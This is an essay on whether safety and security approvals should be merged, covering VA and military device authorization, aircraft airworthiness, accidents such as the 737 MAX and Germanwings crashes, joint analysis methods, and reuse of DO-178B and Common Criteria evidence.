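The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) is civilian, but its hospitals work in a similar way. They have more than 155,000 networked medical devices, according to *MOU 225-25-002*, a 2024 agreement between the FDA and VA's health service.

The Department of Veterans Affairs' *Pre-Procurement Assessment and Implementation of Medical Devices/Systems* (2019) mentions FDA review only in its definition of a medical device. FDA review is one of several features that can cause a product to be handled as a medical device instead of an ordinary computer. It doesn't exempt the product from any part of the security review.

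The hospital's biomedical engineers and the manufacturer prepare five documents that describe the pump and its security features, list its components and network ports, and show how data moves in and out. VA's device security division uses these documents to write a risk analysis, which one of its assessors signs. The division also signs the authorization to connect, on behalf of the authorizing official. The hospital may buy the pump during the analysis but may not deploy it until the analysis is complete.

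In a trade magazine, Pham estimates that the wait is usually six months to a year for a new analysis and a few months for a simple modification. These are not measured averages, but they are close to DHA's own figure.

The wait can also delay security improvements. Pham gives the example of a medication dispenser whose server runs Windows 2012. The hospital can't upgrade the server to Windows 2019 and keep it on the network until VA approves an analysis for the new version. Reviewing the change is reasonable, because a new operating system could break the dispenser, but the hospital has to keep running Windows 2012 during the months it waits for approval.

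### What the second review repeats

The two reviews overlap considerably, though they also look at different things.

| Question | FDA review | Military or VA review |
|---|---|---|
| Does the pump deliver the right dose? | Yes | No |
| What software does it contain? | Yes, from the software bill of materials | Yes, from an inventory of the whole system |
| Which ports does it use, and how does data flow? | Yes, for the design | Yes, for the actual network |
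| Does it have known vulnerabilities? | Yes, from the manufacturer's tests | Yes, with the hospital's own scans at DHA |
| What else on this network could it reach? | Not for a particular hospital | Yes |

Only the last question clearly needs a second official. When the FDA reviews a design, it can assume the network is hostile, but it can't know what else a particular military hospital has connected. An attacker who takes over an X-ray machine might leave its patients unharmed and use it to reach other military computers. The FDA decides on behalf of patients, but the authorizing official also has to consider everyone who depends on the network.

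Some of the repetition has a legal cause. Under the 2024 agreement, the FDA won't give VA a manufacturer's confidential device information unless the owner consents in writing. VA may therefore have to ask for evidence that the FDA already holds. One aim of the agreement is to harmonize the two agencies' requirements, but it doesn't bind either of them to do so.

Independent certification might help. UL's *Strengthening Medical Device Cybersecurity Across the Healthcare Ecosystem* (2021) describes a joint project in which UL, a testing company, compared its device security standard with the VA's requirements and tried out a certified infusion pump on VA networks. The paper concludes that certification could speed up purchases. UL sells that certification, so someone with no stake in the result should check it.

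### Mistaking one approval for the other

Hospital staff sometimes treat FDA clearance as a reason not to fix a device's security. Gutman and Helou, also writing in a trade magazine, say that automated patching would invalidate a device's 510(k) clearance. That claim is too strong, because the FDA generally doesn't need to review a change that only strengthens security. But a hospital could still stop a device from working properly by installing a patch the manufacturer hasn't tested.

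FedTech (2010) reported that the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) couldn't simply delete a suspicious file from a medical device, because doing so might affect how the device operated. Manufacturers had to recertify changes, which slowed down virus protection. VA responded by putting medical devices on isolated parts of its network and limiting what could communicate with them. This reduced the security risk without changing the devices, but isolation doesn't remove flaws in the devices themselves.

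People can also read too much into a security authorization. 24x7's *Respiratory Diagnostic Software Earns ATO Cybersecurity Certification* reports that software for a line of lung-testing devices received a Department of Defense authorization in 2025. The authorization covers only the software's use on the department's networks, with the department's protections around it, but the word "certification" makes it sound like a finding about the product that any hospital could rely on. The authorization doesn't show that the software measures breathing correctly, or that it would be secure in a clinic without those protections.

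### Airworthiness and authorization for one aircraft

The military services, rather than the FAA, certify most military aircraft. They use criteria from MIL-HDBK-516, a DoD handbook that covers subjects such as structures, engines, electrical systems and software. To be airworthy, an aircraft must be able to take off, fly and land safely within its approved limits.

In the Air Force, the program first proposes which criteria apply to its aircraft, and the technical airworthiness authority, a senior engineer outside the program, approves the list. The program then gathers evidence from analysis and tests. If the aircraft fails a criterion, the program manager and chief engineer work out the safety risk and how to reduce it. The airworthiness authority reviews the evidence and the risks before finding that the aircraft complies.

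The same aircraft also goes through the RMF. DoD (2014) already required an authorizing official for "platform IT", the category for computers built into weapon systems, and the 2022 instruction requires one for every system. AFLCMC's *Cybersecurity Assessment and Authorization*, a guide from the Air Force center that manages aircraft programs, refers weapon programs to a separate security engineering process for help with the first four RMF steps and the last one. Assessment and authorization, however, remain in the common process.

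This resembles civil aviation until the final decision. The FAA makes one decision on the whole package, while a military aircraft needs approval from both the airworthiness authority and the authorizing official. Either can refuse even if the other approves.

### The ladder for safety risks

Military programs rate safety risks under a system safety standard, DoD's *MIL-STD-882E*. Engineers rate each hazard by the severity of the worst likely result, from negligible to catastrophic, and by its probability, from improbable to frequent. A table in the standard turns the two ratings into a risk level, and DoD policy says who may accept it:

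| Risk level | Example | Who may accept the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Negligible harm, remote probability | Program manager |
| Medium | Catastrophic harm, improbable | Program manager |
| Serious | Catastrophic harm, remote probability | Program executive officer, who oversees a group of programs |
| High | Catastrophic harm, occasional or more often | Component acquisition executive, the service's top buying official |

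An official at the appropriate level must accept a risk before the program exposes people to it. For serious and high risks, a representative of the equipment's users must also formally agree, according to the standard as quoted in AcqNotes' *Element 7 Accept Risk and Document*. If accidents or experience in service show that a risk is greater than first estimated, the appropriate official must accept the revised risk.

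The standard rates software by the severity of the harm it could cause and how much control it has, not by probability. Software that can cause a catastrophe before a person can intervene gets the most demanding development and testing tasks. If the development program doesn't complete those tasks, it must record a high risk.

The ladder applies to each hazard separately, so officials of different ranks can accept different risks on the same aircraft. The RMF instead has one authorizing official accept the security risk of the whole system. That official can see how several small weaknesses combine, which separate acceptances might hide. But the official who accepts a minor weakness in a payroll system may have the same rank as the one who accepts the security risk of a weapon. Under DoD's 2014 rules, however, an authorizing official needed permission from the component's chief information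 officer to authorize a system with high or very high risk.

Each arrangement can also distort judgment. A program manager who can accept a medium risk but not a serious one has a reason to rate a serious risk as medium. The 2022 instruction requires authorizing officials' annual performance reviews to cover how well they manage and reduce cybersecurity risk. It doesn't require a similar measure of what the mission loses when they refuse or delay authorization, so a cautious official may get a better review than one who is more useful to the mission.

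### Why two signatures can help

A second signature helps most when a change makes equipment safer but also easier to attack. The figures in this example are illustrative.

Suppose a faulty sensor has a 1 in 2,000 chance of crashing an aircraft over the aircraft's life. On the standard's example scale, a probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 1 million is remote. A catastrophic hazard with a remote probability is a serious risk, so a program executive officer has to decide whether to accept it.

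Engineers then add a backup that receives the same data by radio from the ground. If the backup fails independently with a probability of 1 in 5,000, the chance that both fail is:

1/2,000 × 1/5,000 = 1 in 10 million

The hazard is now improbable and the risk is medium, so the program manager may accept it. This is a clear improvement in safety. But an attacker could also use the radio link to send false data, and the risk calculation does not account for attacks.

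Safety approval has moved down to the program manager, the person who most wants the aircraft delivered on time. If the program manager also decided on security, the new risk might get little attention next to the large gain in safety. An authorizing official whom the program manager didn't choose has to look at the radio link and can insist on encryption. The airworthiness authority, in turn, can ask what the aircraft will do if the encryption fails in flight.

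Two signatures also record who accepted which risk. If the aircraft crashes because of false data, investigators can find out whether the authorizing official knew about the radio link. With a single approval, they might find only that someone judged that the benefits outweighed the risks.

All this depends on the evidence that reaches the official, and that evidence can be thin. The accounting firm CliftonLarsonAllen tested 24 VA systems for the VA Office of Inspector General's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). It found that VA's independent assessors could cover only a small portion of the systems that came up for authorization each year. It had also found in the past that people who weren't independent of a system were doing its continuing self-assessments.

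VA rejected the recommendation, saying that NIST doesn't require an independent check of every control before authorization. The auditors agreed that VA could concentrate its independent assessors where the risk was greatest, but said VA had given them no evidence that it did.

The audit covered VA's systems in general, so it doesn't show how well the device security division works. That division is at least separate from the biomedical engineers who manage the devices. But because the division both assesses a device and signs for the authorizing official, the official's signature may add little to the assessor's.

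### Delay, and no one who answers for the whole

Delays in authorization can harm patients as well as frustrate manufacturers. Andrew McGraw, then the Army's chief of medical device cybersecurity, told Crown that overly strict security requirements keep outdated devices in use. The Army got its first RMF authorization for a medical device, a portable X-ray system, only in 2017. The process also applied to devices already on the network, and McGraw's colleagues worried that it would force out working equipment that normally lasts 10 to 12 years.

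If an authorizing official refuses a new scanner, the network is safer, but patients may wait longer for a diagnosis. The FDA has already weighed the scanner's benefits against its risks but has no say in whether a military hospital may connect it. The hospital's director sees the patients who are waiting but, under DHA's procedure, must enforce the authorizing official's decision. Each official can do the job properly without anyone asking whether the hospital would be better off with the scanner.

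Merging the two approvals would be a poor remedy, because the FDA can't judge every military network and an authorizing official isn't qualified to decide whether a scanner finds tumors. Repeating less of the work would help more, as DHA does when it extends an existing authorization to another hospital in 10 working days. So would naming a more senior official to settle conflicts between the two approvals.

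DoD's 2022 instruction already makes program managers accountable for coordinating certain decisions to delay a security fix. They must consult the authorizing official, the sponsors of the system's requirements and the cyber forces. The list leaves out the airworthiness authority and the officials who accept safety risks, even though applying or delaying a security fix can make equipment less safe. A nuclear licensee has to consider the effects on both safety and security before it makes a change. DoD could require the same by adding the safety officials to the list, without changing either approval.

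## Do separate reviews miss hazards? Incidents and studies

Two separate reviews can both miss a hazard, for example when safety officials are left off a list of people to consult. Critics of separate approvals fear that this happens often, but the official records of several well-known accidents and recalls give less support to merging the reviews than the incidents seem to at first. In some cases, specialists had noticed the hazard and nobody acted on it. In others, the gap was within the safety process.

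### A gap within safety: the Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, killing 189 people. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on March 10, 2019, killing 157. Neither crash involved an attacker. In both, a faulty sensor gave too high a reading of the angle at which the wing met the air, and software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down in response.

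According to NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a report from the US accident investigation agency, Boeing had rated this hazard as "major", two steps below catastrophic. The rating depended on four assumptions about pilots:

- They would readily recognize the unwanted movement and counter it with the normal controls.
- They would not need exceptional skill or strength.
- They would act immediately to relieve the force on the controls.
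- They would follow the emergency procedure they had memorized.

Boeing tested the hazard in a simulator by moving the stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, as MCAS would move it. It didn't simulate the false sensor reading that caused the movement on the real flights. That reading also made the captain's control column shake to warn of a stall, and set off alerts about airspeed and altitude. The Lion Air crew faced these warnings while dealing with more than 20 nose-down commands in about six minutes, then lost control.

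The FAA asked an international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, to examine how it had certified the flight controls. The panel's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), describes a hazard that no single group could see in full. Boeing had expanded MCAS during development so that it also worked at low speeds, but some certification documents still described the earlier version. None of the documents Boeing gave the FAA evaluated MCAS as a complete function. The FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work independently, and the FAA board that assessed pilot training wasn't fully aware of it because the draft crew manual no longer mentioned it. FlightGlobal quotes the panel as saying that information about MCAS had gone to "disconnected groups".

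All of these groups worked on safety and toward one certificate, so putting two subjects under one authority doesn't guarantee that anybody will see the whole hazard. The panel recommended that the FAA assess functions at the level of the whole aircraft and that manufacturers have a safety team independent of the designers. It wanted specialists to share more of what they knew without giving up their independence.

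A security review might have repeated Boeing's mistake. Under DO-326A, security engineers would have taken the "major" rating from the safety assessment and asked for level 2 protection, instead of level 3, against an attack that fed MCAS a false reading. But they would have started with the false reading, which Boeing left out of the simulator. If they had tested its effects themselves, they might have found that the safety rating was wrong.

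### A security measure that defeated safety: Germanwings flight 9525

On March 24, 2015, the copilot of a Germanwings Airbus A320 deliberately flew it into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. He set the autopilot to descend about half a minute after the captain left the cockpit. The captain couldn't get back in because airlines had reinforced their cockpit doors after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

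The official investigation, BEA's *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (2016), attributed the crash to the copilot's decision to kill himself and to a medical system that relied on pilots to report their own illnesses. It also found that the cockpit door had made it impossible to enter in time. Someone first pressed the buzzer to request entry about four minutes after the captain left, and the aircraft hit the mountain six and a half minutes after that.

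People responsible for safety helped assess the cockpit door. In 2001, a US team of airplane designers, airlines, pilots and flight attendants considered the door's safety risks and found them small compared with the risk of an intruder. The FAA agreed. The US government also applied its requirements to foreign airlines flying to the United States, through the Department of Transportation's *Security Considerations for the Flightdeck on Foreign Operated Transport Category Airplanes*.

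Regulators later refined the rules to deal with sudden loss of cabin pressure, incapacitated pilots, faulty locks and rescue after a crash. They required a way to enter if the pilots were unable to open the cockpit door, but did not fully consider a pilot who was able to open it and refused.

Safety and security specialists had both discussed the cockpit door, and both assumed that any attacker would come from the cabin. A merged safety and security office could easily have made the same assumption. The discussion needed someone responsible for asking how the door would work if the dangerous person was already in the cockpit.

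There had also been a warning 16 months before Germanwings. In November 2013, the captain of a LAM Mozambique Airlines flight was alone in the cockpit when the plane was set to descend to the ground. The recorder picked up repeated knocking and calls from people trying to get in. The crash killed 33 people.

After Germanwings, an EASA task force acknowledged that regulators had not fully assessed the risk of someone misusing the manual lock from inside. FlightGlobal reported that regulators had accepted manual locks that didn't meet certain requirements because the locks were unlikely to contribute to an accident. Data from 10 European airlines suggested that pilots used the lock only once in 250,000 flights, but that is a poor guide to how often a pilot might misuse it on purpose.

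It is hard to say how many lives a weaker cockpit door would have saved. BEA listed earlier events that involved deliberate or possibly deliberate acts by crew members, or mental disorders. On an EgyptAir flight in 1999, the captain returned to the cockpit while the relief copilot was pushing the nose down, but he could not recover the aircraft, and 217 people died. In two other crashes on the list, a second pilot was in the cockpit throughout and still couldn't prevent the crash. But a locked door is valuable in a case like a JetBlue flight in 2012, when a captain behaving erratically left the cockpit and then tried to get back in with his code. Passengers restrained him while the first officer diverted the flight, and nobody died.

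Even with hindsight, BEA investigators didn't recommend changing the door. They considered fingerprint access for pilots, a key that a pilot could take when leaving, and a door placed behind the lavatory so that pilots wouldn't need to leave the secure area. They concluded that each idea would weaken security or add cost with little or no security benefit.

Three days after the crash, EASA recommended that airlines keep at least two authorized people in the cockpit or provide equivalent protection. BEA saw possible safety benefits but warned that letting another person in could create a new security risk. Although the conflict was now obvious, the door stayed much the same because investigators still considered an attack from the cabin the greater threat.

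### Security weaknesses in devices approved as safe

In August 2017 the FDA announced a recall of about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States from Abbott, which had bought the original manufacturer, St. Jude Medical. An attacker within radio range could have drained a pacemaker's battery or changed how it paced the patient's heart. The FDA knew of no patients harmed this way.

Patients didn't need surgery. A doctor could install new software in about three minutes, while the pacemaker ran in a backup mode. But the update had risks of its own. From experience with earlier updates, Abbott estimated a 0.003 percent chance that a pacemaker would stop working completely. If every patient had received the update, the expected number of failures would have been:

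465,000 × 0.00003 = about 14

The choice was therefore between a small, measurable safety risk and a security risk that nobody could measure. Patients whose hearts could not beat adequately without the pacemaker had more to lose from a failed update, so the FDA advised doctors to consider updating those patients' devices where temporary pacing equipment was available.

Abbott's problems also included a poor handover between security and safety work. In a warning letter in April 2017, the FDA said that the company had failed to carry the findings of an outside security assessment from 2014 accurately into its own risk assessments. The letter concerned implanted defibrillators and related equipment, not the recalled pacemakers. A merged review would have helped only if it had made the people who rated the risks use the findings properly.

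Regulators and researchers can disagree about whether a weakness is deliberate. On January 30, 2025, the FDA and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned hospitals about the Contec CMS8000, a bedside monitor made in China. CISA reported that the monitor contained a "backdoor", a hidden way for a remote computer to replace its files. The monitor also sent patient data to an internet address fixed in its software. Someone who took control of a monitor could make it show false vital signs, although the FDA knew of no injuries or deaths.

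The security company Claroty soon concluded that the cause was probably insecure design, not a deliberate backdoor. Its researchers had found the same address in the manufacturer's instructions for connecting monitors to a hospital's central server.

If Claroty is right, the weakness began as a design error, which is a functional safety matter, but it still gave attackers an opportunity. It is equally dangerous for a nurse to rely on a false heart rate whether or not the flaw was deliberate. The FDA was able to tell hospitals to disconnect the monitors from networks without first determining what the manufacturer had intended. This is an advantage of treating security as part of safety, because with two approvals, officials could have spent time arguing about who was responsible for the problem.

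Both products reached the market before section 524B took effect, so they don't show how well the current review works. They do show that a single regulator reviewing both safety and security can miss a weakness when it has few security requirements.

### The shutdown at the Hatch nuclear plant

Krebs (2008), in *Cyber Incident Blamed for Nuclear Power Plant Shutdown*, reported that on March 7 an engineer installed a software update on a computer on the business network of the Hatch plant in Georgia. The computer monitored chemical and diagnostic data. The update was not a security measure, so the published account doesn't support describing the 2008 shutdown as a case of security work disrupting operations, as people sometimes do.

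When the computer restarted, it reset data on one of the plant's control systems. The safety systems treated the missing data as a drop in the water that cools the reactor's fuel and shut the reactor down. Unit 2 was offline for 48 hours.

The shutdown was a safe response to wrong information. The underlying problem was a two-way link between the business and control networks. A cybersecurity review had already identified the problem, but the company had not yet fixed it. An intruder on the business network might have been able to send bad data over the same link.

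The security reviewers had found the link without help from safety engineers, which weakens the idea that only a joint review could have found the problem. But a safety engineer who knew about the link might have explained that a routine update could shut down the reactor, giving the company a stronger reason to fix the problem quickly.

### Security secrecy and the Fukushima accident

In nuclear power, secrecy kept useful safety knowledge from spreading. Section B.5.b of the NRC's February 2002 security order required US plants to prepare ways to cool the reactor and its spent fuel after a large fire or explosion, using readily available equipment and staff. The NRC had an aircraft attack in mind, but a portable pump can supply water regardless of what destroyed the main pumps.

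On March 11, 2011, a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and knocked out most of its power. Three reactors melted down. A commission appointed by Japan's parliament reported in 2012 that the nuclear regulator had known about B.5.b but had not passed the measures on to plant operators. The commission concluded that the accident might have been preventable if the regulator had passed them on and the plant's operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company, had adopted them.

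Both conditions matter, because a company can know about a measure and still not pay for it. Portable equipment could also have flooded if the company had stored it on low ground. The NRC put the basic requirement into its public reactor rules in 2009, two years before the tsunami, so secrecy can explain only part of Japan's failure to act after that.

Still, this is the strongest of these cases against dividing information strictly between safety and security. A plant must keep attackers from learning which rooms to destroy, but it doesn't need to keep the general value of portable pumps secret. The NRC eventually drew that distinction, and might have done so sooner if safety engineers had reviewed the contents of the security orders earlier.

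### Four ways requirements can affect each other

Ludovic Piètre-Cambacédès and Marc Bouissou, who worked on safety and security at the French electricity company EDF, distinguish four relations between the two kinds of requirements. An earlier paper, *Disentangling the relations between safety and security* (2009), described interactions ranging from reinforcement to strong antagonism.

| Relation | What it means | Example |
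|---|---|---|
| Conditional dependence | One requirement can be met only if the other is | A pacemaker paces correctly only if strangers can't reprogram it |
| Reinforcement | Meeting one requirement helps to meet the other | Removing Hatch's two-way link would stop both stray data and an intruder |
| Conflict | Meeting one requirement makes the other harder to meet | The cockpit door kept out the captain as well as attackers |
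| Independence | Neither requirement affects the other | Encrypting a pump's stored billing codes leaves its motor unchanged |

When safety depends on security, safety engineers need evidence that the security measures work. When the two conflict, someone with authority over both has to choose between them or pay for a redesign. When they reinforce each other, a company can justify one improvement on both safety and security grounds. Independent requirements need no coordination, but engineers have to understand both requirements to know that they are independent.

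A security measure's effect on safety can also change with the circumstances. A firewall usually protects a car's safety systems from malicious messages, but *Security Engineering for ISO 21434* (2020), a paper on automotive security, points out that it could also introduce a fault by wrongly blocking a genuine message. Similarly, the locked cockpit door helped protect the JetBlue flight but endangered the Germanwings flight.

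Safety and security engineers can disagree about how to assess risk as well as about equipment. *Towards the Resolution of Safety and Security Conflicts* includes these differences in tracing conflicts through a system's development and use. The engineers may agree on every fact about a device and still reach different conclusions about whether to release it. The paper looks for solutions in defense in depth, meaning several layers of protection, because both professions already accept it.

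*From antagonisms to synergies* (2025), a systematic review of 213 publications, found far more work on how security affects safety than on the reverse. It also found that researchers concentrate on cases where one harms the other and rarely analyze cases where they help each other. This suggests that the published examples give an unbalanced picture, though publication counts don't show that conflicts are more common than reinforcement in real systems. One published example of conflict is the locked cockpit door, which Karanikas (2018) cites from earlier literature.

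### How joint analysis works

Engineers can analyze safety and security together without merging the approvals. Three methods show how much they would have to combine.

William Young and Nancy Leveson's method, known as STPA-Sec, begins with the losses that people want to prevent and leaves the question of who might cause them until later. It extends STPA, a method of hazard analysis that treats accidents as failures of control. The analysts work through these steps:

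1. They list unacceptable losses, such as deaths or the destruction of an aircraft.
2. They identify the conditions that could lead to those losses.
3. They draw a diagram of who or what controls the system, including the commands that each controller gives and the information it receives.
4. They ask when each command could be harmful. It might be missing, wrong for the situation, badly timed, or applied for too long or too short a time.
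5. They work out how this could happen, whether by accident or through a deliberate act.

In the fourth step, analysts studying the cockpit door would ask when "keep the door locked" is a dangerous command. One answer is when the person inside is crashing the aircraft or can't fly it. They would reach that answer before considering specific causes, such as a sick pilot, a suicidal pilot or a broken lock. This is an advantage over a process that starts by assuming where the attacker is, although the right answer is easy to find after the crash.

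Christoph Schmittner, Zhendong Ma and Peter Puschner tried STPA-Sec on a hybrid vehicle's battery management system and found several limitations in how it handles security. They proposed changes, which they said helped them identify high-level attack scenarios. An analyst who knows a system well may still not know how attackers work, and the diagram in step 3 doesn't supply that knowledge.

Robin Bloomfield and colleagues start from an existing safety case and ask how an attack could undermine it. Suppose a manufacturer claims in a pump's safety case that the pump delivers the right dose, and cites tests as evidence. This argument depends on an unstated assumption that the pump in the hospital runs the same software as the pump in the laboratory. If an attacker can replace the software, the tests are still accurate but no longer support the claim. The manufacturer must also argue, with evidence,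 that only authorized software can run.

Bloomfield's method keeps security and safety distinct. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* explains that a security problem can defeat a safety argument without being simply a safety problem. It also cites guidance from the UK's National Protective Security Authority that a safety case is incomplete if it leaves out the effects of security. A security team can do its own work and then show the safety team which assumptions no longer hold. The method might not reveal the reverse problem, in which a safety feature such as an emergency password helps an attacker.

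The third method combines accidents and attacks in one mathematical model, where each event is either a component failure or a step in an attack. It uses Boolean logic Driven Markov Processes, which resemble the fault trees that safety engineers draw to show how component failures combine into an accident. They also represent the order of events and how quickly each could occur.

*Safety and Security Interactions Modeling Using the BDMP Formalism* applies the method to a pipeline and ranks the ways a dangerous event could occur, whether by accident or attack. It also shows how the model can help engineers choose when safety and security requirements conflict. This is the most ambitious of the three methods because it puts both kinds of risk on one scale, but doing so requires estimates of how quickly an attacker would succeed. If those estimates are guesses, the ranking may depend mostly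 on them. Engineers can test this by varying the estimates to see whether the ranking changes.

### What comparisons and incidents can prove

There is little direct evidence on whether joint analysis finds more hazards than separate analyses that exchange their results. Most of the research proposes methods or demonstrates them on an example. Lisova, Šljivo and Čaušević systematically reviewed the available methods in *Safety and Security Co-Analyses*, starting from the view that a connected system isn't safe unless it is secure. *Model-based Joint Analysis of Safety and Security* (2021) compared 14 modeling approaches and found that large case studies of how safety and security interact were still missing. A method that works on a small example might be too slow or complicated for an airliner.

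Practice may also differ from what a method prescribes. In *Two sides of the same coin*, Glesner, Geysmans and Turcanu (2022) studied high-risk organizations, where academics and institutions have called for integrating safety and security. They note that safety and security policies share some elements, but that recent studies have found differences in how people carry them out. A company could therefore adopt a joint procedure while its specialists continue to work separately.

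Incidents can't fill this gap, because people hear about the hazards that reviews missed and seldom about those they caught. An illustrative calculation shows how misleading this can be. Suppose that a group of systems contains 1,000 serious hazards, and that separate reviews catch 980 and miss 20. A merged review would catch 15 of those 20. But its members would have less time for their own specialties, so they would miss 25 hazards that the separate reviews had caught:

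5 + 25 = 30 missed by the merged review, against 20 by the separate ones

With these figures, merging the reviews would increase the number of missed hazards by half. Merging would still look well supported to an investigator who examined only the 20 known failures, because it could have prevented three-quarters of them. With different figures merging could be the better choice, but the investigator couldn't tell from the 20 failures alone which figures were right.

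The incidents here are an even less representative sample, since people remember them for their death tolls or the number of devices involved. They prove that serious hazards can get past reviewers, but not how often this happens. The 737 MAX and Germanwings cases also give particular reason to doubt that combining the reviews would have been enough.

A better test would give comparable teams the same number of hours to review the same design, containing hazards known to the researchers. Some teams would use a joint method, while others would work separately and exchange findings at fixed points, as Johnson and Kelly propose. The researchers would need to count both the ordinary safety and security hazards that each team missed and those that arise from interactions, because a joint method could catch more of one kind and fewer of the other. They would also need to check whether anyone acted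 on the findings, since at both Hatch and Abbott someone had already found a weakness that the company had not properly dealt with.

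## Can the same evidence serve both approvals, and what happens after an update?

A second approval also takes time and money, and much of the work may repeat what the manufacturer did for the first. Aircraft software is a good test of how much is repeated, because a few companies have taken the same operating system through both DO-178B, the safety standard that preceded DO-178C, and the Common Criteria, a security standard.

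### The Common Criteria and its seven levels

The Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as operating systems, firewalls and smart cards. Ferreira, Kästner and colleagues (2019), in *Design Dimensions for Software Certification*, compared it with DO-178C, drawing on the documents themselves and interviews with 18 experts. An evaluation works roughly like this:

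1. The vendor writes a Security Target, which lists the product's security requirements and sets the scope of the evaluation. It often starts from a Protection Profile, a ready-made set of requirements for one type of product.
2. The vendor gathers evidence that the product meets those requirements.
3. A private laboratory, which the vendor chooses, checks the evidence, runs its own tests and looks for vulnerabilities.
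4. An oversight body checks that the laboratories apply the standard consistently.

The standard has seven evaluation assurance levels (EALs). EAL 1 means "functionally tested" and EAL 7 means "formally verified design and tested", which requires a mathematical specification of the design. A higher level means evaluators examined the product's security features more rigorously, not that the product has more of them. A product could therefore reach a high level against a short list of requirements.

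DO-178C's levels depend on the worst effect of a failure, while the choice of EAL depends on the threat and the value of the information at risk, as software executive Joseph Jacob explained in Aviation Today (2006). US evaluations no longer offer a choice of EAL and instead require strict conformance to an approved Protection Profile, which makes newer US certificates harder to match with DO-178C levels.

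### How much the two standards overlap

Researchers at the University of Idaho were studying this overlap by 2002, the year of their conference presentation *Merging Safety and Assurance* (2002). Carol Taylor, Jim Alves-Foss and Bob Rinker compared DO-178B with the seven classes of assurance requirements that the Common Criteria then had. Fleischman, Smith and Multari (2008), in *Networked Local Area Networks in Aircraft*, a Boeing study that the FAA funded, reproduce the result:

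| Common Criteria class | DO-178B counterpart |
|---|---|
| Configuration management | Software configuration management |
| Development | Software development process |
| Life cycle support | Software planning process |
| Tests | Software verification process |
| Delivery and operation | None |
| Guidance documents | None |
| Vulnerability assessment | None |
| None | Software quality assurance |

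Four of the seven classes in the table have a counterpart, but the share of the work that carries over may be larger or smaller, because the classes are broad and can involve very different amounts of work. The three classes without a counterpart cover important opportunities for an attacker, who might tamper with software during delivery, exploit a badly configured system or find a flaw that the developer missed.

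The Idaho researchers also suggested that security functions at EAL 5 were directly comparable to DO-178B level A software. Fleischman and colleagues adopted this comparison as a stopgap and recommended at least EAL 5 for security controls that support level A software. The flight software itself would stay under the FAA's usual process.

However, they called this kind of matching "necessary but inadequate", because it had no mathematical basis and the two standards address different concerns. They wanted penetration tests, in which testers try to break in, and a line-by-line inspection by someone who understands how attackers exploit bugs. DO-178B already requires source code reviews for critical software, so this inspector would be reviewing the same code for a different purpose.

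### An operating system that passed both

INTEGRITY-178B, from the US company Green Hills Software, is a separation kernel, a small operating system that keeps programs on one computer from interfering with each other. Safety engineers want this separation so that a fault in a minor program can't disrupt a critical one, and security engineers want it so that secret data can't leak into an unclassified program. Because both want the same property, this should be one of the easiest cases for sharing evidence.

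The software has had level A approvals on aircraft since 2002, according to a product listing in Military & Aerospace Electronics. By August 2005, Green Hills Software (2005) was reporting that an evaluation at EAL 6+ was in progress (the plus sign means extra requirements). The certificate is dated September 1, 2008, according to sec-certs' *Comparing certificates*, and Green Hills Software (2008) announced it that November as the first of its kind for an operating system.

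The security evaluation therefore took at least three years, even though the company already had level A evidence. Some of that time was probably due to the difficulty of going first, but some went into work that DO-178B doesn't require. In an interview with VITA Technologies, Green Hills' Kleidermacher said that experts from the National Security Agency (NSA) received the source code and tried to find vulnerabilities in it. The certificate also lists an analysis of covert channels, which are ways to leak information through something not meant for communication, such as the timing of a program's activity.

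Green Hills doesn't appear to have published the cost of the evaluation, but there are rough figures for safety certification alone. According to Aviation Week's *While It Might Take Only One Man-Year*, code that takes one person-year to write for level A could take 6 to 10 person-years to certify. RTI, which sells communications software with ready-made certification evidence, puts the cost of custom avionics software and its evidence at about $100 per line:

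10,000 lines × $100 = $1 million

RTI has a commercial reason to make custom work look expensive. But if certification takes several times as much effort as writing the code, reusing even part of the evidence could save a lot of work.

Jacob argued in 2006 that adding a security certification to a safety certification took a "manageable and affordable" amount of extra effort, though his company sold software for this market. Three years is a long time to wait for the added certification. He also warned that certification is much harder if the developer didn't plan for it from the start.

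The certificate covered one version of INTEGRITY-178B on one type of computer card. A later version with new networking features needed its own certificate, which Green Hills Software (2011) announced in March 2011. Safety evidence has similar limits. Green Hills Software says it produces data and verifies the software for each certification program and its hardware, reusing what it can from earlier programs.

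The NSA retired the Protection Profile for separation kernels in 2011, explaining that conformance alone didn't give enough confidence in the security of the larger system around the kernel. Aviation Today's *Relevance of Separation Kernel Protection Profile for Avionics Systems Debated* (2020) showed that the industry was still arguing about whether the profile mattered for aircraft.

### Which evidence transfers

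Three kinds of evidence transfer fairly well:

- **Configuration control** records exactly which files make up a version. Both reviewers need this to know that the software they examined is the software that customers receive.
- **Traceability** links each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. Code with no requirement behind it could be a leftover that causes a fault or a hidden way in.
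- **Test records** show whether the software met its requirements. An article in VITA Technologies recommends adding security requirements to the software's safety requirements, so that the safety tests cover both.

Even this evidence may need rewriting. Blasum and Tverdyshev prepared Common Criteria documents for a separation kernel that already had DO-178B certification. In *From a DO-178B Certified Separation Kernel to Common Criteria Security Certification* (2011), they explain that DO-178B assumes a rigorous process applied to a whole product, which is typically small or new. The Common Criteria also allows developers to improve existing systems gradually when redoing the whole design isn't feasible. Developers therefore emphasize different things when they present evidence for each standard.

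Threat analyses, penetration tests and failure analyses are much less useful for the other approval, although aviation's security engineers do borrow severity ratings from safety work. If testers can't break into a pump, that doesn't show that the pump delivers the right dose.

The same feature can pass a safety review and fail a security review. A checksum, for example, is a short number that a computer calculates from a block of data. If electrical noise changes the data, the number no longer matches and the computer rejects the data. This makes a checksum a good safety measure, and tests can demonstrate that it works. But an attacker who changes the data can calculate a new checksum. The FDA therefore tells device manufacturers not to rely on cyclic redundancy checks, a common type of checksum, for security.

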